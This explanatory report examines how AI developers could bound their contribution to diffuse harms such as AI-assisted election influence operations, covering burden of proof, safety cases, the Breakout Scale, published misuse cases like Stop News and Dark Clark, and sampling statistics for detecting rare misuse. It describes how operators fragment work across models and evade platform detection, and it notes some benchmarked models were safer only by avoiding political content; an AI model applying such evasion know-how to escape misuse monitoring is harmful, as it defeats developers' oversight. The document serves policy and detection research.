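# How AI developers could prove that they contribute little to societal harms they cannot observe

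## What would a developer have to prove, and why can it not simply look?

An AI developer is a company or group that trains an AI model and then releases it or sells access to it. Developers know a lot about their models but little about what happens to the output. For many harms, this matters less because other people can detect the harm. When criminals use a chatbot to help them break into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital notices, the police investigate, and someone can ask the developer to search its logs.

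A diffuse harm offers no such starting point, because no single victim or act reveals it. Many actors cause it together, and it spreads thinly over many people. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes this pattern in public institutions, where millions of AI-written comments can distort what an agency takes to be public demand, even though one alone may do no harm. This can happen even when every answer the models give is helpful, harmless and within the developer's rules.

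Election manipulation is the standard example of diffuse harm, though not all of it is diffuse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that in January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire. That was one act on a known date with a countable audience, and investigators set out to trace the source. An influence operation, which tries to shape public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it, can instead consist of thousands of unremarkable posts over many months.

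### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose an operator paid by a foreign government wants to lower turnout in a port city for a regional election. The operator asks a chatbot for a short post in the voice of a retired dockworker who has voted all his life and no longer sees the point. The request doesn't mention a campaign or a false identity, and a novelist might ask for the same thing. The developer has a record of this step (the account, the prompt and the answer) for as long as it keeps its logs. If the operator instead uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer has no record.

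The operator pastes the text into a spreadsheet with eighty other posts, cuts a sentence and adds the name of a local shipyard. Only the operator has that file. A second company's model translates the post, and a third company's model makes a portrait of the dockworker. Each company could find its own fragment in its logs but could not tell from it what the whole operation was for.

The operator then publishes the post from a social media account they bought. Everything since the post was copied has happened off-platform, meaning outside the developer's own service, so the developer has no records of it. The social media company has records of who opened the account, how many screens showed the post, and who shared it. But when somebody copies the post into a family group on an encrypted messaging service, even that company can't count how many people see it there.

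A woman in the port city reads it on the bus. Nobody records whether she believed it, or whether she had already decided to stay at home. The state may know whether she voted, since officials in many countries mark names off a roll. How she voted is deliberately kept secret, and hardly anyone would want a developer to be able to find out.

A similar real case came in October 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation that worked through a front think tank in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops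 that used ChatGPT*, reported that much of what the think tank published appeared to be original research by its employees, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. OpenAI nevertheless put the operation in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Most of the campaign took place outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI's logs could not record it.

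### Four claims

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path to harm into stages. Someone uses a model in a way that could do damage, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. For elections, the paper treats the initial harm as voters holding false views about the election that they would not otherwise hold. The wider impacts include a result that departs from what voters want.

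A lot sits inside that definition of initial harm. The material has to reach voters, it has to change their minds, and the change has to be one that would not have come about anyway. A developer who wants to show that its contribution is small therefore has four claims to support:

- Use: how much misuse of its model there is.
- Spread: how far the outputs travel.
- Effect: what they change in what people believe or do.
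- Difference: what would have happened without this developer.

The four factors roughly multiply. Suppose the operator in the port city publishes 2,000 posts with 500 readers each, and one reader in 1,000 stays at home as a result. Half of those people would have stayed at home anyway, because the operator would have used a rival's model. The developer's marginal contribution, which is the harm that occurs minus the harm that would have occurred without the developer's model, is then 500 lost votes. If those 2,000 posts are only the tenth that the developer knows about, the true number of posts is 20,000 and the marginal contribution is 5,000 lost votes.

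The developer can come close to measuring only the number of posts, and a low number doesn't limit how many people read them. One post shared by a celebrity can reach more readers than the other 1,999 combined. A small readership doesn't guarantee a small effect either. A false closing time for the polling station might keep more people from voting than any number of gloomy posts from a dockworker, and a few hundred people can decide a close local race. Even a large effect doesn't show that the developer's model made a difference, since a rival's model might have produced the same post.

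Because the factors are multiplied, the developer need not show that every one is tiny. One very small factor can be enough, provided that something limits the others. But the sum leaves out damage that does not belong to any particular post or reader. Bernardi and colleagues mention one example, the "liar's dividend". Once people believe that they cannot tell fakes from genuine recordings, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

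Existing evidence tends to cover one factor at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 76,977 participants in which conversations with AI models shifted agreement on policy issues by 12 percentage points. This measures the effect on people who had agreed to pay attention. The same report notes that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little sign of people widely sharing the content, and that distributing content often costs more than making it. Those investigations cover spread, but only in operations that the companies caught. Content from undetected operations may have spread differently, so the two kinds of evidence together still don't put an upper limit on the total harm.

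### Who has to convince whom

The burden of proof is the rule that settles who loses if the evidence is insufficient, so it matters a great deal when records are missing. Lawyers divide it into two duties. A party with the duty to produce evidence must present enough for the question to be worth deciding. A party with the duty to persuade loses if the judge or regulator is still undecided after seeing all the evidence. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be, which in common-law courts is usually "more likely than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.

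The two duties can fall on different parties. A regulator could require the developer to hand over its logs and still have to show that the dockworker's post and others like it led to lost votes. Whichever party has the duty to persuade would lose nearly every time, because neither can observe what the reader was thinking.

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should bear that burden. It objects to the habit of presuming an AI model safe when testers have found nothing dangerous. It argues that the worst outcomes far outweigh the gains from an earlier release, that tests may miss many kinds of danger, and that developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors.

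The point about missed dangers applies fairly easily to election manipulation, but the point about expertise and access applies only in part. A developer knows its model better than an auditor does, but it knows less about the dockworker's readers than the social media company does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists developers' better access to information among the reasons for making them justify their own systems. That reason mostly doesn't apply to harms outside the developer's platform. Reversing the burden of proof, as with the rebuttable presumption of defect in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), is one legal response to missing evidence.

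### A bound instead of a denial

No developer could prove, under any rule, that its model did no harm, because that claim covers every output and every reader, and a single counterexample would disprove it. A search that finds no harm does not prove the claim, because a search will often find nothing when there is only a little harm to find.

A search can support only an upper limit on how common a harm is. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 conversations at random, reads them all without error and finds no propaganda. If one conversation in 1,000 were propaganda, a sample of that size would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05). The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the share is below one in 1,000, but not that it is zero. On a service with a billion conversations, a share just under that limit would still mean nearly a million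 pieces of propaganda.

For evidence to support a claim even in principle, the claim must therefore specify a quantity, a bound and a level of confidence. "With 95% confidence, our model caused the loss of fewer than 1,000 votes in this election" has the right form, whether or not anyone could back it up. Statistics cannot determine what the bound should be, because that depends on the election. Losing 1,000 votes would not change the result of a national landslide but could decide a council election.

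### Affirmative safety and the safety case

Two proposals for governing advanced AI use bounds of this sort. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set an acceptable threshold for each. Developers would have to show that they stay below each threshold, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. One precedent the paper cites is nuclear power, where reactor developers must show that a design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. Its illustrative thresholds for AI include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that becomes a major threat to national security or democratic institutions.

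They suggest evidence from tests of the model's outputs, study of its internal workings, guarantees about how the developer built it, and the company's information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. A developer could supply all of this without learning whether anyone read the dockworker's post.

A developer could present such a proof as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues give it four components. The scope fixes the system and the conditions of its use, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance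 per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths, and the argument is that it lacks the ability to cause one. They do not expect certainty, because new evidence can always overturn a claim that looked sound.

Both ideas come from industries in which harm occurs as a distinct event. If a reactor core melts, everybody hears about it, so experience can correct a mistaken argument. Buhl and colleagues want AI developers to update their safety cases in a similar way after release, for instance by tracking how often a safeguard works in practice. Diffuse harm may not produce such an event. Some AI-assisted manipulation probably accompanies every large election by now, so its probability is close to one and a regulator needs to know the amount instead. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 for a "major threat" assumes that someone can tell when manipulation has become major, but a harm that builds up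 post by post may have no clear point at which it becomes major.

Testing the model in advance is also harder. A laboratory can check whether a model will explain how to make a toxin, but it has no equivalent red line for the dockworker's lament, which takes the same skill as writing fiction or speeches. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on real material from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed operations, many of the safer models were safer because they avoided political content altogether. Such a result is some evidence about use, but not about how far content spreads or whether it changes votes. Buhl and colleagues concede in a note that a safety case may need separate arguments about "the diffuse effects of widespread use". They concentrate on capabilities because developers' own safety frameworks do.

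*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that capability tests show what a model can do but do not directly measure the risk it poses. According to the paper, there is no scientific consensus on how to get from test results to real-world impact, especially where impacts emerge beyond the level of the model. It also warns that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, as they are in the port city. Information gathered after a model's release could help connect test results to impact, but the paper finds that developers disclose little about how people use their models and that the main incident databases rely on voluntary reports. For influence operations, outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to publish about the misuse they catch.

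## What do developers now report about misuse, and what can the reports show?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish reports on misuse they have caught. Most are case studies in which investigators describe who seemed to be behind an operation and what they used AI for, and sometimes estimate how far it got. OpenAI alone exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

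### How a case comes to light

The companies start their searches from different evidence, which affects what they can find. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), started with hackers and influence operators it was already tracking and looked at what they had asked Gemini, Google's chatbot. This works well for known operators but will rarely reveal a new one. Anthropic uses its own models to summarise and group conversations with its chatbot, Claude, so its analysts can notice a suspicious pattern without already knowing whom to look for. Microsoft also monitors what state-backed operators publish on the open web.

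OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a large case that grew from a small lead, some AI-generated social media posts advertising the International Burke Institute. The institute claimed to be an expert community based in Israel and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. None of the website's articles came from ChatGPT. OpenAI's logs contained the advertising, but the investigators had to find the rest through ordinary research on the open web.

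The published cases tend to follow a template, with headings such as "Actor", "Behavior" and "Impact". OpenAI usually names the country the accounts seem to come from and the language of the prompts, and includes sample posts with screenshots and the follower counts of the accounts that posted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also includes tables that sort the operators' techniques into standard categories, so that other investigators can compare cases.

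The reports leave out most of the data a statistician would ask for. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 report that it had banned "a cluster" of accounts, but did not say how many there were, how much text they had produced or how long they had been active. Readers also don't learn how many other suspicious accounts the investigators checked and cleared, or what share of all conversations their tools cover.

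Developers have a good reason for some of this secrecy. One group of operators that OpenAI banned in 2026 had written a study of Facebook's defences, with advice on keeping backup accounts and hiding the coordination between accounts. Such operators could use a description of OpenAI's detection methods to evade them. But it's harder to see how they would benefit from knowing the number of banned accounts.

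### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation got. Ben Nimmo set out the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), when he was director of investigations at the research company Graphika. He is now a principal investigator at OpenAI, so the company grades operations with a tool that one of its own investigators designed.

The scale's lower levels depend on how many platforms and communities the material has reached, and its higher levels on who outside social media has picked it up.

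| Category | How far the operation has spread | A case that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese-origin accounts posting about US tariffs and technology (June 2026) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | "Stop News", after OpenAI lowered its rating (October 2025) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute (August 2026) |
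| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the material | Iranian articles under invented bylines (October 2026) |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" (October 2026) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None by October 2026 |

In practice, the line between Categories 2 and 3 depends on whether real people have joined in. An operation can post on five platforms and stay in Category 2 if only its own fake accounts respond. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category 3 because its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although its posts elsewhere typically got few views.

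The scale's main advantage is that outsiders can apply it, because it relies on "external data", meaning data available to the people who identify and expose operations. Brookings, the think tank that published it, describes it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. It therefore measures spread, the second of the four claims a developer has to support, rather than effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that rigorously assessing digital influence requires estimating what people would have done otherwise, and that reach is useful only as a step towards such an estimate. By that standard, even a Category 5 rating does not show whether anyone changed their mind.

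The category numbers also only rank operations. A Category 4 rating does not mean twice the damage of a Category 2 rating, and the ratings of ten Category 1 operations cannot be added into a meaningful total. A developer that wants to put a bound on its contribution therefore cannot convert a list of ratings into a number of voters affected.

### Stop News

OpenAI first reported in October 2024 on Stop News, a Russian operation whose websites posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. A marketing company seems to have run it, since the same accounts also produced advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the operators' second attempt after their ban.

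They pasted long Russian texts into ChatGPT, asked for video scripts, and had the scripts translated into French. They also asked for descriptions and hashtags to help people find the videos. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently to give to another company's video model. The finished videos went onto YouTube and TikTok. Some featured an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia.

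OpenAI could match the footage in one video to prompts in its logs, but it could not confirm which service had produced the footage or the newsreader. A caption in the same video contained a French grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation. The investigators could not see how the caption was made, but they concluded that somebody had probably transcribed it from the soundtrack and that nobody with good French had proofread it.

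The audience was small. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four reposts. On TikTok, the most viewed video had 63,300 views and the least viewed had 87. The YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

In 2024 OpenAI had put the operation in Category 3, largely because several UK websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and independent researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the websites to add their material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI accepted the finding and lowered the operation's rating to Category 2.

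OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, though the correction also made the misuse of its product look less serious. The original mistake came from evidence outside ChatGPT, and outsiders with no access to the logs found it. They could check OpenAI's claim because the supposed partners were public websites. If OpenAI had made the opposite mistake and overlooked an audience in private messaging groups, outsiders would have had much less evidence to check.

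### The data centre posts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI had a direct financial interest in the report's subject. The operators of the first cluster seem to have worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's reporting about electricity prices, and posted the results next to links to real news stories. Operators of the second cluster produced comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy.

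The investigators also described a set of X accounts that claimed, falsely according to OpenAI, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI's models had apparently written none of these posts, but the company linked the accounts to the second cluster by their behaviour on X. Accounts making the claim had reposted text that the cluster wrote with ChatGPT, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two groups were "likely" part of one operation.

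OpenAI put the activity in Category 1 because it found little or no engagement with most of the posts and no sign that they had spread further. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported the campaigns' ratings as 1 and 2. A rating of 2 would make some sense for the first cluster, because OpenAI also wrote that the cluster's material had appeared on several platforms, and its definition of Category 1 allows for only one.

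CyberScoop noted that OpenAI, which has sought to raise large sums to build data centres in the US, "is not a neutral party" in this debate. Many Americans dislike data centres regardless of Chinese influence. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more people opposed having a data centre built near them than a nuclear power plant. CyberScoop also pointed out that OpenAI did not claim the posts had shifted public opinion. SlashGear's headline attributed that claim to OpenAI anyway, although the article reported that the campaign had gained little traction. A company can describe a failed operation accurately and still leave readers with the impression that its critics are foreign agents.

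OpenAI has an interest in giving the operation a low rating, which suggests that misuse of its product did little harm. It also has an interest in publicizing the operation, because doing so draws attention to foreign involvement in a debate that threatens its building plans. Neither interest shows that the findings are wrong. Outsiders can look at the remaining posts on X, though X appears to have suspended some of the accounts that OpenAI used to connect the two groups. They cannot see the prompts, which are a large part of the evidence that the operators were Chinese. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI chose not to report another operation of the same size whose message suited it better.

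### Dark Clark

Dark Clark, OpenAI's name for the Russian operation with the front think tank in Latin America, is the most serious case so far on OpenAI's own ratings. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) was its first report of disrupting a Category 5 operation. Few earlier campaigns had risen above Category 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

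The Russian operators ran the think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The center publicly focused on relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI had found more than 60 articles published through the center. The operators had also used ChatGPT to write documents about wages, hiring and dismissals, and OpenAI inferred from these that they controlled the center and were not just watching it.

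The operation also spread fakes. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hold responsible for atrocities. They reported to their superiors that some schools did so and sent back photographs. OpenAI could not rely on those reports alone, but it found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. During protests in Bolivia the same month, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

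A politician's public reaction is the kind of evidence that Category 5 requires. Johnson also took the fact-checks and official denials as signs that the false stories had reached many people. That inference is reasonable, but a government may deny a rumour early to stop it from spreading, so a denial does not show how many people believed it.

It is much less clear what the rating shows about ChatGPT, since the operators mainly used it for internal reports. OpenAI warned that the group used these reports to take credit for events it had nothing to do with. Antoniuk reported that the operators also used ChatGPT for some of the campaign material, such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of these circulated online. OpenAI thought the operation closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making parts of the work easier.

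The Breakout Scale rates the whole operation, including what the unwitting researchers wrote and what the newspapers printed, so the rating doesn't measure how much ChatGPT contributed. Dark Clark could have reached Category 5 with only a little help from ChatGPT, and an operation that uses ChatGPT for every word may stay in Category 1. OpenAI's August report on the Burke Institute described "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity" under separate headings, but it gave a single rating for both.

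The same October report covered an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen online outlets, under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the operators' social media comments in Category 2. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk noted, though the articles often drew few reactions. The outlets that journalists at the US broadcaster NPR identified included the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site. Daily Kos told NPR that this section is separate from its staff's reporting, and the site warns readers that no editor reviews community posts before they appear. One such outlet doesn't overturn the Category 4 rating, but it raises a difficulty similar to the one with Stop News's UK "partners", because whether material on a respectable website counts as a breakout depends on how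 it got there.

### Operations that do not want an audience

Some operations would fail if they became widely known. In April 2025 Anthropic reported on a company that sold political influence to clients and ran more than 100 fake social media personas. Claude wrote comments for the personas and decided when each should comment on, like or share a real person's post. The company wanted the personas to build lasting relationships with real users, and a viral post would have drawn unwanted attention. Anthropic concluded that investigators need to supplement the Breakout Scale with new measures of relationships and of how well fake personas fit into a community.

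*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, takes up that suggestion. It argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral, and that the gap between what the scale measures and what operators do will probably grow as AI expands their abilities. The paper's proposed framework also covers community integration, conversations between one person and an AI, and information already inside a model. The last two may involve no public post to count.

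OpenAI ran into the same limit in a case it called "Vague Focus". It rated only the public-facing part of the operation, at the low end of Category 2, and stated that it had too little evidence to assess the operators' social engineering (tricking particular people into giving up information or access).

Efforts to silence people are even harder to rate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with status reports on "cyber special operations". The tactics in these reports included filing abusive complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed and impersonating US officials to frighten critics. If these tactics succeed, people don't write posts they otherwise would have written, and a scale that tracks content from platform to platform can't measure that effect.

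### What the reports achieve

Even so, the reports have practical uses. OpenAI shared what it knew about the Burke Institute with Meta. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta then disrupted related activity on its own platforms and found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic websites. OpenAI's published account did not mention those papers. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to report as routinely as social media companies do, because AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss.

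The operators' use of chatbots for office work has helped investigators. OpenAI sometimes sees the memo in which an operator tells a superior what a fake account was for, while a social media company sees the account and its posts. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that the Dark Clark documents contained information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

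Outsiders can add evidence that the developer may not have. In July 2026 the investigative group INPACT published invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. The Dark Clark operators had often asked ChatGPT about Politology and had claimed credit for some of its known work. According to Lautman, neither INPACT nor OpenAI established that Dark Clark and Politology were the same organisation. But OpenAI and Anthropic could each search their records for a name on an invoice.

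Publication may also change what operators do. VIGINUM observed that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta had written about it. OpenAI saw the same drop on its own services, but also more text and more scripts for short videos, so the operators seem to have changed methods rather than scaled back.

The cases also contain some evidence about how far posts spread. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI compared posts that a Russian operation had generated in a single batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, most likely because the accounts that published them differed in popularity.

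### A count without a total

These reports don't show how much misuse there is. The thirty operations that OpenAI exposed in two and a half years are the ones it caught and chose to publish. Estimating the total requires the detection sensitivity, which is the probability that the company notices an existing case of misuse. Assuming OpenAI publishes every operation it notices, there were about 33 operations if it notices 90% of them and 1,000 if it notices 3%. The case reports are compatible with both totals, so estimating the sensitivity requires other methods.

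Undetected operations may also differ from the detected ones. OpenAI has caught operators who used a commercial chatbot in Russian or Chinese, sometimes to describe their operation to their boss. More careful operators may leave fewer traces. One account can also be a small part of an operation. OpenAI banned a single account in the case of the user with links to Chinese law enforcement, but that user's reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the operators ran on their own machines. ChatGPT had refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it.

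The other developers' figures have similar gaps. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of the use of Gemini by influence operators. This figure covers only operators Google already knew about, and Google gave no total. In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft counted more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over twice as many as a year before. The increase could reflect more fakes, better detection or both. Microsoft also didn't break down the count by which developers' models made the content.

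Developers have promised more openness before. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to assess their models for the risk, try to detect such content and tell the public what they were doing. The accord was voluntary and covered only audio, video and images. It did not cover written posts that posed as the views of ordinary people, even if a foreign government had paid for thousands of them.

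The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, checked on these promises in early 2025. It had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts because the accord had not set up any independent check. The signatories also had not agreed on a figure to report, such as the number of deceptive items found per million generated, so a diligent company could not have shown that it was doing better than a careless one.

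The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score was about 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. How people use models after release, and what impact that has, were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Even detailed weekly case studies could reveal very little about either, because readers would not know how many conversations the developer's investigators had searched or how much they had missed.

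## When does finding nothing show that there is little to find?

A developer that finds no misuse may have very little of it, or may have searched badly. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. In that case, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. A developer that answered the equivalent questions with numbers could calculate an upper limit on misuse from a search that found none.

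### The rule of three

A developer that draws n conversations at random and finds no misuse can state with 95% confidence that misuse makes up less than about 3/n of conversations. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is why 3,000 clean conversations in the earlier example put the share of propaganda below one in 1,000.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed complication rates of zero for keyhole surgery. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out a risk above 5%, but not a risk of 4%.

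Suppose a chatbot developer checks 100,000 random conversations and finds none that helped an influence operation. The upper bound on the rate of such misuse is then 3 per 100,000, but only if the detector catches every case in the sample. If it catches one in five, the bound of 3 per 100,000 applies only to detectable misuse. The bound on all misuse is five times as high, at 15 per 100,000, or 150,000 conversations on a service with a billion.

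The developer could halve that bound by checking twice as many conversations or by improving the detector so that it catches two cases in five. Checking more conversations is inexpensive if a model reads them. But a larger sample doesn't help with misuse that the detector always misses. The detector may almost always miss requests like the one for the dockworker's post, because they look like requests from a novelist.

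The bound also doesn't estimate the true share, which can be much lower. A small developer with 300 clean conversations can only claim a share below 1%, even if nobody has ever misused its model. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety, the rule can similarly make side effects nobody has seen look more common than they are.

### When misuse comes in clusters

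One operator with a few accounts may produce thousands of posts. This doesn't affect the bound if the developer draws conversations one at a time from the whole service. But the developer has good reason to draw whole accounts instead, because an influence operation may be recognisable only across many conversations.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer draws 1,000 accounts and reads 100 conversations from each, so it still reads 100,000 conversations. If an operator's account contains only propaganda, reading the other 99 conversations adds almost nothing to reading the first, so the developer has had only 1,000 separate chances to find an operator. The bound is then 3 accounts in 1,000, which is a hundred times weaker than 3 conversations in 100,000.

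The detector's mistakes can cluster too. A detector that catches one case in five might catch a fifth of every operator's conversations, and so eventually flag almost every large operation. Or it might catch everything from one operator and nothing from four others who write in a language it handles badly. The average detection rate is the same, but in the second case the developer could run the detector on every conversation on its service and still miss four operations out of five.

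### How social media companies measure prevalence

Social media companies already use random samples to estimate prevalence, the share of all uses, accounts or posts that are harmful. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that the company samples views and counts how many showed content that broke its rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Meta compares this to air-quality stations, which measure the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

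The sample includes rule-breaking posts that nobody had detected or reported, which a count of removals leaves out. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges this limitation in the company's "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that Meta found before a user reported it. The rate was above 97%, but it did not measure the hate speech that Meta missed. A list of banned ChatGPT accounts also leaves out undetected misuse.

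According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21%. Google's *Transparency Report* similarly estimates the share of YouTube views that go to videos that break the platform's rules, excluding spam.

YouTube's method for estimating the share of views that break its rules would suit a developer looking for rare misuse. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how a classifier first gives each video a risk score. YouTube then samples thousands of views a day, taking a disproportionate number from the riskier groups, and corrects for this when it calculates the total. In Barnett's illustration, the safest group has 80% of the views but about half of the sample. For early 2021, YouTube estimated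 that 0.18% of views broke its rules, give or take 0.01 percentage points.

Barnett, a statistician at MIT whom Google paid for the review, judged the method statistically sound but did not evaluate the quality of the human reviewers. Their quality matters because the margin of error covers only random variation in sampling. If every reviewer overlooks the same kind of violation, the estimate will be too low, and the margin of error will not widen to reflect the mistake.

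Changes in labelling can also look like changes in prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed an apparent rise in adult nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, to better training and procedures for reviewers. On YouTube, a stricter gambling policy slightly raised the rate of violating views in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A developer that reported the prevalence of misuse would have to fix its definition in advance, or publish figures under both the old and new definitions whenever it changed the definition.

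AI developers have published some figures of this kind for other harms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was more than a million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably.

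A reviewer can usually judge a conversation about suicide or a nude photograph from its content, but the dockworker's post breaks the rules only because of who ordered it and why. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. That estimate is closer to what a developer would need, but many fake accounts belong to spammers and have nothing to do with elections.

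### How vets show that a disease is absent

Countries restrict trade in animals from places that can't show they are free of a disease, so veterinary authorities have to combine several imperfect searches to show it. Absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", a low share of animals that they assume would be the minimum infected if the disease were present. They then calculate the probability that their searches would have found at least one case at that level.

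This probability, S, is the sensitivity of the whole search, whereas detection sensitivity applies to a single case. For n random tests, S = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × detection sensitivity)ⁿ. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) describes how to estimate S for several kinds of surveillance and combine the estimates, even when some are not based on random samples. A developer could use this method to combine random checks, automated alarms and tips from outsiders.

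Suppose three such searches would have found the problem with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.28, so S is 0.72. If the same careful operators tend to evade all three, S is lower. Martin and colleagues' method includes ways to allow for this.

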